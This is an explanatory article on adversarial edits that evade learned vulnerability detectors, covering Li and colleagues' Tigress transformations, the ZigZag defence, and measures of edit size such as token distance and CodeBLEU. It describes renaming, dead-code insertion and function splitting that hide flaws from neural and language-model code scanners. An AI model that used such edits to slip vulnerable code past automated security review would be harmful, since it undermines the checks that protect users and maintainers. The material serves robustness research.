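# How Large Must a Code Change Be to Fool a Learned Vulnerability Detector?

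## What is a learned vulnerability detector, and what counts as fooling it?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. A learned vulnerability detector is a neural model that labels source code as vulnerable or not. The model can be anything from a small recurrent network to a large language model. Older tools that examine code without running it mostly apply rules written by experts, while a learned detector gets its criteria from examples. Developers either train a model on functions labeled as vulnerable or not, or ask a general language model to judge the code.

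Nobody writes down the criteria a learned detector uses, so it is hard to know in advance which features of the text its verdict depends on. Researchers have repeatedly changed verdicts with edits that preserve both the program's behaviour and its flaw. It is much less clear how small such an edit can be, partly because "fooling a detector" can mean several things.

### Input and output

Most detectors in the research literature receive only part of a program, either a whole function or a slice. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, describe a slice as a small number of statements related in meaning. For a function that copies a string, the slice might hold the buffer's declaration, the loop and the copying line, and omit any logging code in between, which would then never reach the model. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in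 *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked the labels of existing datasets by hand and found flaws, including race conditions, that they could not judge from a single function because the fault lay in how several functions interact.

A learned vulnerability detector usually outputs a number. In the notation of Li and colleagues, a detector D gives a program q a probability Pr(D, q) of being vulnerable, and labels it "vulnerable" if that probability exceeds a threshold δ. The label doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold. With δ at 0.5, a program that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99 get the same label, though a drop of 0.01 would be enough to change the label of the first.

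Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold δ. A low threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms, which add up quickly because most code is sound. Ding and colleagues therefore propose capping the false alarm rate, at 0.5% of sound functions in their own tests, and then measuring how many flaws the detector misses.

### The main kinds of detector

The first neural detectors treated code as a sequence of tokens, which are its names, keywords, operators and constants. VulDeePecker, which *Security Is Relative* (2026) describes as a pioneer, fed slices to a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary. Convolutional networks instead slide small pattern-matching filters over the sequence. Li and colleagues tested one that takes whole functions as input.

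Graph networks treat code as a graph rather than a flat sequence. *Devign* (2019) combines a function's syntax tree, its possible execution paths and the flow of values between its variables into one graph, and its network passes information along the edges. Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, report a graph detector that performs nearly as well as large language models at a hundredth of their size.

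Developers pre-train a code model on a large amount of unlabelled code, then fine-tune it (train it a little further) on labelled vulnerabilities. CodeBERT and CodeT5 are the usual examples. Both are tiny by present standards; the versions that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned have 125 million and 60 million parameters, respectively.

A large language model can be used without fine-tuning. The user puts the function into a prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step, and the model answers in words. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) traces the further move to agents, systems in which a language model chooses tools, runs them and acts on the results. If an agent runs the suspect program and records a crash, renaming identifiers in the code does not change that evidence. Findings about models that only process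 source text therefore need more work before they can be applied to such an agent.

Language models now check code automatically before it joins a project, usually in a pull request, which is a developer's proposal to merge a change into shared code. The tool in Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* reviews each new pull request and posts comments on it. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) announced a similar service in July for languages that the company's older analyser, CodeQL, does not cover. Its findings cannot block a merge, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*. GitLab's *Automated MR Security Reviewer*, which describes a trial, tells staff not to merge or block anything based on the output alone.

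OpenAI's scanner can act as a gate. *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path* explains that a team can choose the severity at which the check fails, although OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* recommends starting with comments only. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) describes language-model detectors as pass/fail checkpoints already in use at scale. That looks slightly overstated judging by the vendors' own documents, in which gates are possible but comments are more common. If a gate misses a flaw, the flaw gets through, whereas if a scanner that only comments misses it, there is still a human reviewer, who may or may not look.

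In the same article on its scanner, OpenAI warns that repeated scans can differ even when the configuration stays the same, and that a finding's disappearance does not prove that the code was fixed. If a detector that generates its answers changes its verdict after an edit, that is little evidence that the edit caused the change until someone has also scanned the unedited code several times.

### The conditions for an adversarial example

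An adversarial example is an edited program that the detector gets wrong although it got the original right. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, set three conditions. Write f for the detector, x for the original program, x′ for the edited one and y for the true label. Then:

- the verdict changes from right to wrong, f(x′) ≠ f(x) = y;
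- the edited code still obeys the grammar of its language;
- the edited code does exactly what the original did, with the same result for the same input.

Li and colleagues add that the flaw itself must survive. In C, this is a separate requirement from identical behavior, because the language standard does not define what happens once a program writes past the end of a buffer. A tool can therefore preserve everything the standard does define and still remove the overflow. Researchers differ in how strictly they check these conditions. Sun and colleagues, for example, test that the edited code parses and compiles but do not claim that it runs identically.

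An edit can also cause the opposite error, making the detector classify a safe program as vulnerable. There is no flaw to preserve in this case, and the harm is a false alarm.

Some researchers add further requirements. Li and colleagues rule out obfuscation (deliberate scrambling of code) because users may refuse scrambled code from a stranger. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lists stealth as a requirement, meaning that the edit should look natural enough to pass inspection by people and machines.

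None of this limits the size of the edit. Du and colleagues refer to "slight perturbations" but don't quantify "slight", and Li and colleagues say they use the term whether or not the manipulation is small. So a study can report thousands of adversarial examples without showing that any of the edits was small.

### A toy function and four edits

The following C function copies `len` characters into a buffer that has room for 16.

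```c
void save_name(const char *src, unsigned len)
{
    char buf[16];
    unsigned i;
    for (i = 0; i < len; i++)
        buf[i] = src[i];
    store(buf, len);
}
```

Nothing stops `len` from exceeding 16, and when it does the loop writes past the end of `buf` into neighbouring memory. (Whether a large `len` ever arrives depends on the callers, which a function-level detector does not receive. Assume that it can.)

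Three edits leave the function's job and its flaw as they are. The first renames `buf` to `tmp`, in all three places where the name occurs. The second inserts one unused statement, `int unused = 0;`, below the declaration of `i`. The third turns the `for` loop into a `while` loop:

```c
    i = 0;
    while (i < len) {
        buf[i] = src[i];
        i++;
    }
```

Li and colleagues show the same exchange of loops in a real function with a known integer overflow (CVE-2012-0849). The transformation tool also split that function in two.

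The fourth edit inserts `if (len > 16) return;` just before the loop. Like the unused statement, it is a single short line, but it fixes the flaw. A detector that now classifies the code as "not vulnerable" is therefore correct and has not been fooled.

Real repairs are often this small. Ding and colleagues mention adjusted buffer sizes, corrected data types and added checks, and they collected 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, each pair sharing at least 80% of its text. So ignoring small edits would not make a detector reliable. It has to keep its verdict after the first three edits and change it after the fourth, and it can't distinguish them by the amount of changed text. The toy function only illustrates the arithmetic, and no one claims that any of these edits fools any detector.

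### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a detector's mistakes. The false-negative rate is the share of flawed programs that it passes as sound, FN / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of flawed programs it misses and TP the number it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of sound programs that it flags, FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of sound programs it flags and TN the number it passes. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that the edits make wrong.

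Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 flawed functions, and edits then hide 20 of those 80 from it. The attack success rate is 20/80, or 25%. The false-negative rate rises from 20% to 40%.

The success rate excludes the 20 functions that the detector missed from the start, because they had no correct verdict to overturn. Counting them as successes would credit the attacker with the detector's ordinary errors and raise the rate to 40%. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 20% and make a poor detector look robust, which is the distortion that Sun and colleagues warn against.

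The rule of leaving out a detector's original errors matters more when the detector makes many of them. Du and colleagues' fine-tuned CodeBERT was right on 98.7% of a Java test suite, so the rule hardly changes its results. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the language models that Sun and colleagues tested, caught only 22.4% of 5,000 flawed functions before anyone edited them. The attack success rate against it covers only about 1,100 functions and excludes the other 3,900, which an attacker could have submitted unchanged. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the detector's performance on unedited code.

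The success rate also depends on the attack used. Du and colleagues count a program as a success once the attack finds an edit that works, so a failure shows only that this attack found no such edit. Another permitted edit might still work. When the detector is a language model, researchers must also decide which outputs count as a verdict. Sun and colleagues count an evasion as successful only if the model explicitly answers "benign" in the prescribed format, and they count refusals and unreadable answers as failures to evade.

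### Why code has no faint changes

Researchers knew about adversarial examples in image recognition before anyone looked for them in vulnerability detection. A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, and an attacker can add a small amount to each. If the change is visible, the attacker can make it smaller, and mathematically there is no smallest possible change.

Code does not allow this, because there is nothing halfway between `buf` and `tmp`, or between `<` and `<=`. Yang and colleagues also point out that not every token can be changed. In the toy loop, for example, replacing `<` with `<=` would copy one character too many. The smallest change to the detector's input is one whole token. Even when an edit only adds a blank line, the software that splits the text into tokens either discards the line, leaving the model's input unchanged, or passes it on as a token. A legal edit often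 changes several tokens, because a rename has to change every use of the name.

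## Why was it an open question whether small changes are enough?

By 2019 researchers knew that one small edit could change the output of some neural models that read code. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) limited themselves to one edit per program, either renaming a variable or declaring an unused one. Attacks on image models use faint noise, but "every change is perceptible in code", so they limited the number of edits instead.

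None of the models they tested was a vulnerability detector, and there were reasons to think that detectors might behave differently.

### A single edit against other code models

Yefet and colleagues tested models on two tasks. In the first, a model called code2vec reads the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name from about 200,000 possibilities. It correctly predicted the name `sort` for one sorting method, with a probability of 98.5%. After the researchers renamed the method's array variable, it predicted `contains` with an even higher probability.

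The second task, variable misuse, is closer to finding bugs. A graph network receives C# code with one variable blanked out and chooses which of two to five variables belongs in the gap. A wrong choice puts a bug into the program. But the network never has to judge whether finished code contains a flaw.

Renaming one variable changed 94% of code2vec's correct predictions, and adding one declaration changed 78%. A single rename succeeded 42% of the time against GGNN and 16% of the time against GNN-FiLM, the two graph networks.

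Yefet and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Code2vec is a shallower network than the graph networks, has about 350 million parameters to their 11.5 million at most, and has vastly more possible wrong answers. A vulnerability detector has only one wrong answer for any program, which might make it harder to fool than any of these models. But the models differed in all three ways at once, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

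The new names were searched edits, chosen using the model's gradients. Yefet and colleagues also tried random changes, with the same number of attempts. Random names still changed 66% of code2vec's predictions. For GGNN, searched names changed 42% of predictions, but random characters in a variable's name changed fewer than 4%. Testing GGNN with random changes alone would have made it seem almost immune to renaming.

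### Why detectors might have been different

*AdVulCode* (2023), which presents an attack on vulnerability detectors, gives three reasons why the usual edits might fail against them:

- Many detectors replace the programmer's names with neutral symbols before the network reads the code. In the toy function, `buf` might become `VAR1`, and after the rename `tmp` would become `VAR1` too, so the network would receive exactly the same input.
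- A slice would leave out the line `int unused = 0;`, which has no connection to the loop, so the network would never receive it.
- Changes to the structure of the code do reach the network, but they are usually large.

Each reason applies only to some detectors. A detector that takes whole functions as input receives the unused statement, and CodeBERT receives names as the programmer wrote them. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, reports that a later renaming attack succeeded against CodeBERT in vulnerability prediction.

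Li and colleagues had a more general doubt, which was that edited code must still work and keep its flaw, a requirement with no counterpart in images or speech. This limits the permitted edits, and there might be no small one among them that fools the detector. The doubt seems weaker than the ones about names and slices, because a careful rename easily meets the requirement.

### Four detectors and eight transformations

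Li and colleagues then tested vulnerability detectors directly, in what they describe as the first study of its kind. They chose four detectors that differ in input or architecture. One applies a recurrent network to slices. Two take whole functions as token sequences, one using a convolutional network and the other a recurrent network. The fourth represents functions as syntax trees and uses code2vec to turn the trees into numbers.

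The slice-based detector was a serious target. *SySeVR* (2018), the paper that introduced it, reports that in four software products the detector found 15 vulnerabilities missing from the US National Vulnerability Database. Seven were previously unknown, and the vendors had silently fixed the other eight.

Li and colleagues collected 6,803 C programs, each either vulnerable or patched, from that database and from a reference collection of labelled test code. They trained the detectors on 80% of the programs and kept the rest for testing.

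They made the edits with Tigress, a tool that automatically rewrites C programs. They applied eight of its transformations, one at a time, to every program:

- One replaces text strings with calls to a function that generates them.
- One reorders a function's arguments or adds bogus ones.
- One flattens a function, removing some of its control flow.
- Two merge several functions into one, with or without flattening.
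- Three split a function into several, in different ways.

These edits followed the same fixed rules for every program and were chosen without consulting a detector, so the results show what happens when nobody searches for edits that fool it.

| Detector | Flaws missed, original code | Flaws missed, original and edited code | False alarms, original code | False alarms, original and edited code |
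|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, recurrent | 9.9% | 68.1% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Functions, convolutional | 18.8% | 49.9% | 10.5% | 41.6% |
| Functions, recurrent | 12.0% | 46.3% | 7.3% | 38.7% |
| Syntax trees, recurrent | 12.4% | 45.9% | 7.3% | 37.7% |

The figures for edited code also include the unedited test programs, so they slightly understate the effect of the edits. On edited programs alone, the slice-based detector missed an average of 74.8% of flaws across the eight transformations.

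The slice-based detector was the best of the four on the original code but missed the most flaws after the edits. Li and colleagues suspect that slices are more sensitive to changes in the vulnerable lines because they are shorter than functions. But the three function-level detectors missed fewer flaws partly because they flagged far more code, both flawed and sound. When Tigress split functions at the top level, the convolutional detector flagged 42.4% of flawed functions and 58.3% of sound ones. The other two function-level detectors also flagged sound functions more often than flawed ones, so all three did worse than guessing against that transformation.

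Rewriting on this scale seems to have made the code so unlike the training examples that the detectors' criteria no longer applied. That is a serious weakness, but it is different from many ordinary programs being so close to the threshold that a small edit would change their classification.

Li and colleagues also tried the transformations on known vulnerabilities in real software: the video library FFmpeg, the network analyser Wireshark and the encryption library OpenSSL. They hid 19 of these vulnerabilities from the slice-based detector, and between 8 and 12 from each of the others.

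### How much the tool rewrote

According to the Tigress documentation, a top-level split divides a function's main list of statements into two new functions. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the function with the integer overflow CVE-2012-0849, much more changes than this description suggests.

One of the new functions contains the assignment `lev = decomp_levels`. The other contains most of the remaining code and takes nine arguments, all pointers (memory addresses that let a function reach another function's variables). Every use of the original variables now goes through a pointer. The tool also turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and replaced arrays with pointers and named constants with plain numbers.

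A split of the toy function, written by hand in the same style, looks like this:

```c
void save_name_split_1(const char **src, unsigned *len,
                       char (*buf)[16], unsigned *i)
{
    *i = 0;
    while (*i < *len) {
        (*buf)[*i] = (*src)[*i];
        (*i)++;
    }
}

void save_name(const char *src, unsigned len)
{
    char buf[16];
    unsigned i;
    save_name_split_1(&src, &len, &buf, &i);
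    store(buf, len);
}
```

The function still copies too many characters when `len` exceeds 16, but its eight lines have become sixteen, ten of them new. A detector that processes one function at a time now receives the overflowing write and the call to `store` in separate functions.

Some of the extra changes probably have nothing to do with splitting. According to its developers, Tigress works on top of CIL, a program that reads C code into a standard internal form. Named constants of this kind are replaced with plain values before a program like CIL can parse the code. If loops are also converted at this stage, every edited program in the experiment carried these changes, even where the chosen transformation was slight. The published error rates cover the original programs and each of the eight transformations, but not programs that Tigress read and printed back without transforming,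 so it is hard to attribute the result to any one kind of edit.

This matters most for the transformation that sounds smallest, which reorders or adds arguments. It did the least damage to all three function-level detectors, which missed between 34.5% and 39.4% of flaws after it. These results don't show that a fairly small edit is enough, because we don't know how much else Tigress changed in those programs.

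Using Tigress is also in some tension with Li and colleagues' own requirement to avoid obfuscation. They say that none of the eight transformations involves it, but Tigress's developers call their tool an obfuscator and warn that each added transformation makes the code longer and more complex. A reviewer would surely notice a function whose name ends in `_split_2` and whose nine arguments are all pointers.

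### Did the flaws survive?

Li and colleagues relied on Tigress's design to preserve each program's behaviour, but they checked by hand that the vulnerabilities remained. They marked each vulnerable line in the original programs so that they could trace it into the edited versions. Experts then spent about 105 hours examining the edited versions of 200 randomly chosen vulnerable programs and confirmed that these contained the same vulnerabilities.

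None of the 200 randomly chosen programs had lost its flaw, which is fairly strong evidence that the changes rarely removed flaws. If more than about 1.5% of all the programs had lost theirs, a sample of that size would have included one with at least 95% probability. Repaired flaws therefore cannot explain why a detector that used to miss one flaw in ten now missed most of them.

### The ZigZag defence

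The obvious defence is adversarial training, which adds transformed programs to the training data. Li and colleagues found that this cut the share of flaws that the slice-based detector missed from 68.1% to about 32%. They argue that it leaves many programs so close to the boundary between the two labels that a slight change can still flip the detector's answer.

Their alternative, ZigZag, gives the detector two classifiers instead of one. Both work from the same features, which are the numbers that an earlier part of the network computes from the code. For a program x, write c₁(x) and c₂(x) for the probabilities of a flaw that the two classifiers report. Training then has three steps:

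1. Train the features and both classifiers to label the original programs correctly.
2. Hold the features fixed and push the classifiers apart. They must still label the original programs correctly, but training now rewards a large difference |c₁(x) − c₂(x)| on the transformed programs that at least one of them gets wrong.
3. Hold the classifiers fixed and adjust the features to make |c₁(x) − c₂(x)| small on all the transformed programs.

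Steps 2 and 3 then alternate, eight times for the slice-based detector. If two classifiers with very different boundaries still agree about a transformed program, the features have probably captured something the transformation did not change. An attacker would also have to fool both classifiers. Step 3 rewards agreement, not correctness, so the method depends on the original programs to keep the shared answer right.

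Li and colleagues trained ZigZag on three of the eight transformations and tested it on all eight. The slice-based detector missed 19.2% of flaws, down from 68.1%, and its false-positive rate fell from 19.9% to 8.4%. On unedited code it missed 10.9%, one percentage point more than before, but raised fewer false alarms. Training took 11.5 hours, up from 2.5.

The defence also worked against transformations it had not been trained on. The slice-based detector's miss rate was only 2.8 percentage points higher under the five unfamiliar transformations than under the three familiar ones. This result is encouraging, but all eight transformations come from the same tool, Tigress. If Tigress leaves common traces in everything it rewrites, ZigZag may partly have learned to ignore those traces.

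ZigZag's protection was incomplete even against the same tool. Li and colleagues had hidden 19 real vulnerabilities from the slice-based detector. ZigZag caught each of them in at least one edited version, but it missed 12 of them in another edited version.

### Two questions in one remark

Li and colleagues list as a limitation that their attack "incurs a large degree of manipulation to the source code". They leave open whether ZigZag would withstand small manipulations, adding "assuming it is possible" in brackets.

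The remark contains two questions that need different evidence. The one in brackets is whether a small edit can fool a detector at all. The other is whether a defence trained on large edits would stop small ones.

To show that a small change is enough for a given program and detector, somebody has to set a size limit and find a permitted edit within it that changes the verdict. One such edit answers the question for that limit and every higher one, since a higher limit permits everything that a lower one does. But an edit that works under a high limit does not show that a smaller one would work, so the ZigZag experiments could not answer the question. Suppose a detector gives the toy function a score of 0.99 and the fully rewritten version 0.2. The score might have crossed the threshold after a single rename, or only once the whole function had changed, and the error rates would be the same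 either way.

Yefet and colleagues, by contrast, made small edits, but the models they tested did jobs other than vulnerability detection. Later studies tested small edits on vulnerability detectors. In *HogVul* (2026), for instance, edits that the paper describes as subtle hid confirmed vulnerabilities from detectors built on language models.

The second question is harder to answer with a yes. A defence stops small edits only if every permitted small edit fails, and ZigZag was tested on at most eight fixed rewrites of each program. If ZigZag had withstood every possible edit up to the size of a Tigress rewrite, it would have withstood the small ones too, but these rewrites are a tiny sample of those edits, and all of them are large. The random names that barely affected GGNN show how such a sample can mislead when nobody has searched for the edits that work.

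It is unclear what a search against ZigZag would find. The defence might do better against small edits than large ones, because its two classifiers are meant to protect programs near a boundary, where one would expect small edits to succeed. But its training examples all came from Tigress. Such training could teach a detector to disregard long argument lists and rewritten loops, but a plain rename by hand has neither, so the training might not help against it.

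## How is the size of a code change measured?

Before anyone can look for the smallest edit that fools a detector, they have to choose a measure of size. Write d(x, x′) for the distance between a program x and an edited version x′ under the chosen measure, and f for the detector. If the detector labels x correctly, the size of the smallest successful edit is

s(x) = min { d(x, x′) : x′ ≡ x and f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

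Here x′ ≡ x means that the two programs behave identically and that any flaw in x remains in x′. So s(x) is the distance from x to the nearest equivalent program that the detector classifies differently.

The one-line repair of the toy function therefore doesn't count. If a detector labels every program as vulnerable, no edit of any size changes its output, so s(x) is infinite even though the detector is useless.

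The value of s(x) is specific to one program, one detector and one measure of size. Most studies permit only certain kinds of edit, such as renaming. The smallest successful rename is never smaller than s(x), but it can be larger, because another kind of edit might fool the detector with a smaller change.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a successful edit of size 3, then s(x) is at most 3. It could still be 1 or 2, because the attack may not have tried every smaller edit.

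Most attacks stop at the first success. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents ALERT, an attack that starts by renaming variables one after another until the detector's prediction changes. The earlier renames stay in place, even if the last one alone would have been enough. ALERT tries the most influential variables first, which tends to keep the number of renames low, but it doesn't check afterwards whether each was necessary.

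Showing that three renames are the minimum means ruling out every permitted edit with one or two. Suppose the toy function has four names that can change (`src`, `len`, `buf` and `i`), each with 30 possible replacements, the number that ALERT keeps. There are then 4 × 30 = 120 ways to rename one variable and 6 × 30² = 5,400 ways to rename two. For a function with 20 names, the figures are 600 and 171,000. Checking all of these is feasible for a small model, but it would leave most renames untested, because programmers can choose from far more than 30 names. A lower limit that covers every possible rename needs a proof, which the section on defences discusses.

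### Setting a limit in advance

A study can avoid some of this difficulty by fixing a limit k before the attack starts. Each success then shows that s(x) ≤ k for that program, so the success rate is a lower bound on the share of programs that an edit within the limit can flip. Yefet and colleagues did this by allowing one rename or one new declaration per program.

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) requires the size of the change to stay below a maximum θ and the similarity between the original and edited code to be at least ε. In its experiments, the attack could change up to 40% of the tokens, and the similarity score, which has a maximum of 1, could fall to 0.5. These limits are loose. In the toy function, 40% would be 20 tokens, more than all the occurrences of its four variable names combined.

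The edits were much smaller than the limit. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model that Jha and Reddy tabulate, the attack changed between one and three tokens on average, and in the ninth it changed ten. A limit alone can give a poor idea of how large the edits are, so a study should report both the limit and the actual size.

Jha and Reddy also varied the limit for one model, CodeT5, on translating C# into Java. Translation quality fell further as they allowed more changes. A curve like this is more informative than a single success rate because it shows how much each increase in size adds to the attack's effect.

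The experiments are weak evidence about s(x) as defined here, though, because the tasks were translation, repair and summarization rather than vulnerability detection. The attack also didn't have to preserve the program's behaviour, and some of the one-token changes were small only because they broke the code. Three annotators checked samples of the edited code and found that on average 60% of the Java, 70% of the C# and 76% of the Python was syntactically correct.

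### Counting the changes

The most common way to count changes is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i items of one sequence and the first j items of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if item i of the first sequence equals item j of the second, and 1 otherwise. The three options are to delete an item, insert one, or match or replace one. The items can be characters, tokens or lines, and the choice makes a large difference.

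The toy function has 52 tokens, counting brackets and punctuation. Renaming `buf` to `tmp` replaces three tokens, one for each occurrence. Each replacement changes all three letters, so the character distance is 9. Renaming `i` to `j` replaces six tokens and six characters. The second rename is therefore twice as large as the first when measured in tokens, but a third smaller when measured in characters.

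Two other measures are specific to renaming, or nearly so. Du and colleagues define the identifier change rate over a set of edited programs as

ICR = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

where program i has mᵢ identifiers and the attack renamed nᵢ of them. Yang and colleagues use the same formula for ALERT but count only local variables. Both renames of the toy function change one name out of four, or 25%, if parameters count as variables. If the two function names, `save_name` and `store`, count as well, the rate is 17%.

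Because the formula adds up the names across programs before dividing, programs with many names dominate the result. Suppose an attack renames two of the four names in one program and two of the 40 in another. The ICR is 4/44, or about 9%, while the average of the two programs' rates, 50% and 5%, is 27.5%.

The token change rate is the number of changed tokens divided by the total. It is 3/52, or 5.8%, for `buf` and 6/52, or 11.5%, for `i`. When an edit adds tokens, the rate depends on whether the total is counted before or after the edit. The table below uses the total before the edit and measures the number of changed tokens by token edit distance. The last column is the number of lines removed plus the number added, as in diff tools, so a line with one changed word counts twice.

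| Edit to the toy function | Variables renamed | Token edit distance | Token change rate | Lines removed and added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `buf` to `tmp` | 1 of 4 | 3 | 5.8% | 6 |
| Rename `i` to `j` | 1 of 4 | 6 | 11.5% | 6 |
| Add `int unused = 0;` | 0 of 4 | 5 | 9.6% | 1 |
| Replace `for` with `while` | 0 of 4 | 12 | 23.1% | 5 |

Renaming `buf` is the smallest of the four edits by tokens but ties for the largest by lines. The added statement is the smallest by lines, but its character distance is 20, counting indentation and the line break, which is more than twice that of renaming `buf`. The identifier change rate is zero for the two kinds of edit other than renaming, however large they are, so it can't be used to compare renaming with them.

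Syntax-tree edit distance applies the same idea to the tree that a parser builds from the code. It counts the node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. Renaming `buf` relabels three leaves. The added statement needs about five new nodes (the declaration, its type, its initialiser, the name and the value), depending on the parser. Changing the loop relabels one node from `for` to `while`, but it also moves the increment, `i++`, from before the loop's body to after it. The usual form of the measure has no operation for moving a node, so it counts the move as a deletion and an insertion, which gives a harmless rearrangement a fairly large distance.

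Whether one attack makes smaller edits than another may depend on which of these measures the researchers chose. Du and colleagues compared attacks that rename identifiers on three tasks, including vulnerability detection. On average, ALERT renamed the smallest share of identifiers, while ACCENT changed the smallest share of tokens. One likely reason is that ALERT ranks each variable by its total influence across all its occurrences. This favours names that occur often, and renaming one of those changes many tokens.

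The character distances in the same study averaged between 110 and 127, depending on the model under attack. Du and colleagues define the distance for one token, but no ordinary name needs that many changes, so the figures are presumably totals for all the replaced tokens in a program. An attack that only renames identifiers can thus alter over a hundred characters.

Averages like these also depend on which programs they include. A failed attack has no successful edit to measure, so each attack's average covers only the programs it flipped. ALERT succeeded much less often than MHM, an older attack that picks new names at random from a fixed list. ALERT's successes may therefore be concentrated among programs that were already close to the threshold, where a small edit is enough. A fairer comparison would use only the programs that both attacks flipped and report how many there were.

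### Scoring similarity

Other measures give a score for how alike the two programs are. One of the most common compares embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts pieces of code. If u and v are the embeddings of the original and edited programs, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score can't be worked out by hand for the toy function because the embeddings come from a trained model.

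*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares three attacks on vulnerability detectors in this way. ALERT, which only renames identifiers, averaged 97.67%. The paper's own attack, Strike, which also inserts and rearranges code, averaged 97.38%. CODA, which borrows names and structures from programs with the opposite label, averaged 93.40%.

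A score of 97.67% corresponds to an angle of about 12 degrees between the embeddings, and 93.40% to about 21 degrees. Neither angle has a fixed meaning in terms of tokens or lines, so 97.67% does not mean that 2.33% of the code changed. Knowing the typical score for two unrelated programs would help in interpreting these figures. If it were 90%, CODA's 93.40% would indicate almost no resemblance.

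This measure is also partly circular, because Duan and colleagues use CodeBERT's embeddings both to choose among candidate edits and to score the result, which gives their attack an advantage. ALERT similarly gives priority to names whose embeddings are close to the original's. CodeBERT is also one of the models under attack. Evidently, an edit can leave CodeBERT's general-purpose embedding of a program almost unchanged and still change the prediction of a detector fine-tuned from CodeBERT.

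CodeBLEU works quite differently. Researchers developed it to compare generated code with a reference solution, and it combines four scores:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

BLEU measures how many short runs of tokens the two programs share, and BLEU_weight does the same with extra weight on the language's keywords. Match_ast compares their syntax trees, and Match_df compares how values flow between variables. In *HogVul*, as in much other work, each score has a weight of 0.25.

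To compute BLEU by hand, let pₙ be the share of runs of n consecutive tokens in the edited program that also occur in the original, for n from 1 to 4. Each occurrence in the original can be matched only once. If the edited program is at least as long as the original, BLEU = (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼.

After `buf` becomes `tmp`, 49 of the 52 single tokens still match. Each changed token breaks two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, so the shares that still match are 45/51, 41/50 and 37/49, and BLEU is 0.85. For the added statement, the four shares are 52/57, 51/56, 49/55 and 47/54, and BLEU is 0.90. The added statement therefore scores as the smaller edit, although it involves five tokens and the rename only three. BLEU penalises changes scattered through the code more than changes in one place, and a rename is nearly always scattered.

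Changing one token lowers BLEU sharply in a short snippet. If the fifth token of a ten-token snippet changes, the score falls to 0.66. This may partly explain why the edits in Jha and Reddy's study had CodeBLEU scores of only 53 to 69 out of 100, even though most involved few tokens. Broken syntax would also have lowered the scores.

### A puzzling set of CodeBLEU scores

*HogVul* reports CodeBLEU for three attacks on vulnerability detectors. ALERT renames variables. DIP inserts dead code, which has no effect on what the program does. HogVul, the paper's own attack, combines renaming with changes to control structures such as loops. The ranges below cover detectors built on CodeT5, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a model related to CodeBERT and trained partly on data flow.

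| Dataset | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 0.52–0.53 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.80–0.84 |
| DiverseVul | 0.29–0.32 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.84–0.91 |
| BigVul | 0.31–0.33 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.92–0.96 |

Taken at face value, these scores mean that renaming changes a program far more than adding dead code or rewriting its loops. Some difference in this direction is expected because of how BLEU treats scattered changes. *HogVul* attributes DIP's high scores to the syntax tree and data flow, which barely change when an attack only inserts dead code.

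A consistent rename doesn't change the structure of the syntax tree or the flow of values. The usual implementation of CodeBLEU compares the tree's node types, ignoring names, and replaces variables with numbered placeholders before comparing data flow. A pure rename therefore scores 1 on both parts, so its total score is at least 0.5 even if no run of tokens matches. For the toy function, renaming `buf` would give a CodeBLEU score of about 0.92.

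Six of ALERT's nine scores are between 0.29 and 0.33, well below that floor. The experiment may have used a version of CodeBLEU that compares names as well as structure, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores, because HogVul's edits also include renames and still score at least 0.80. ALERT may have renamed many more variables per program, but this is hard to tell without the four component scores. Until someone explains ALERT's scores, they are weak evidence that renaming is a larger change than inserting dead code.

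ALERT's renames thus score around 0.3 to 0.5 on one scale and nearly 98% on another. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, but they come from different measures and separate experiments, so combining them into one ranking would be misleading. It is also unclear how far the programs differ. Duan and colleagues say they tested vulnerability detection on the Juliet suite of C test programs, but the sizes of their training and test sets, and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76%, are identical to those that Yang and colleagues report for functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, the two projects in the Devign dataset.

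### How natural the edited code looks

If a person reviews the code, whether the edited code looks suspicious matters more than how many tokens changed. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that adversarial examples should look natural to human judges. They cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which bad names or violations of coding conventions accounted for 21.7% of patch rejections.

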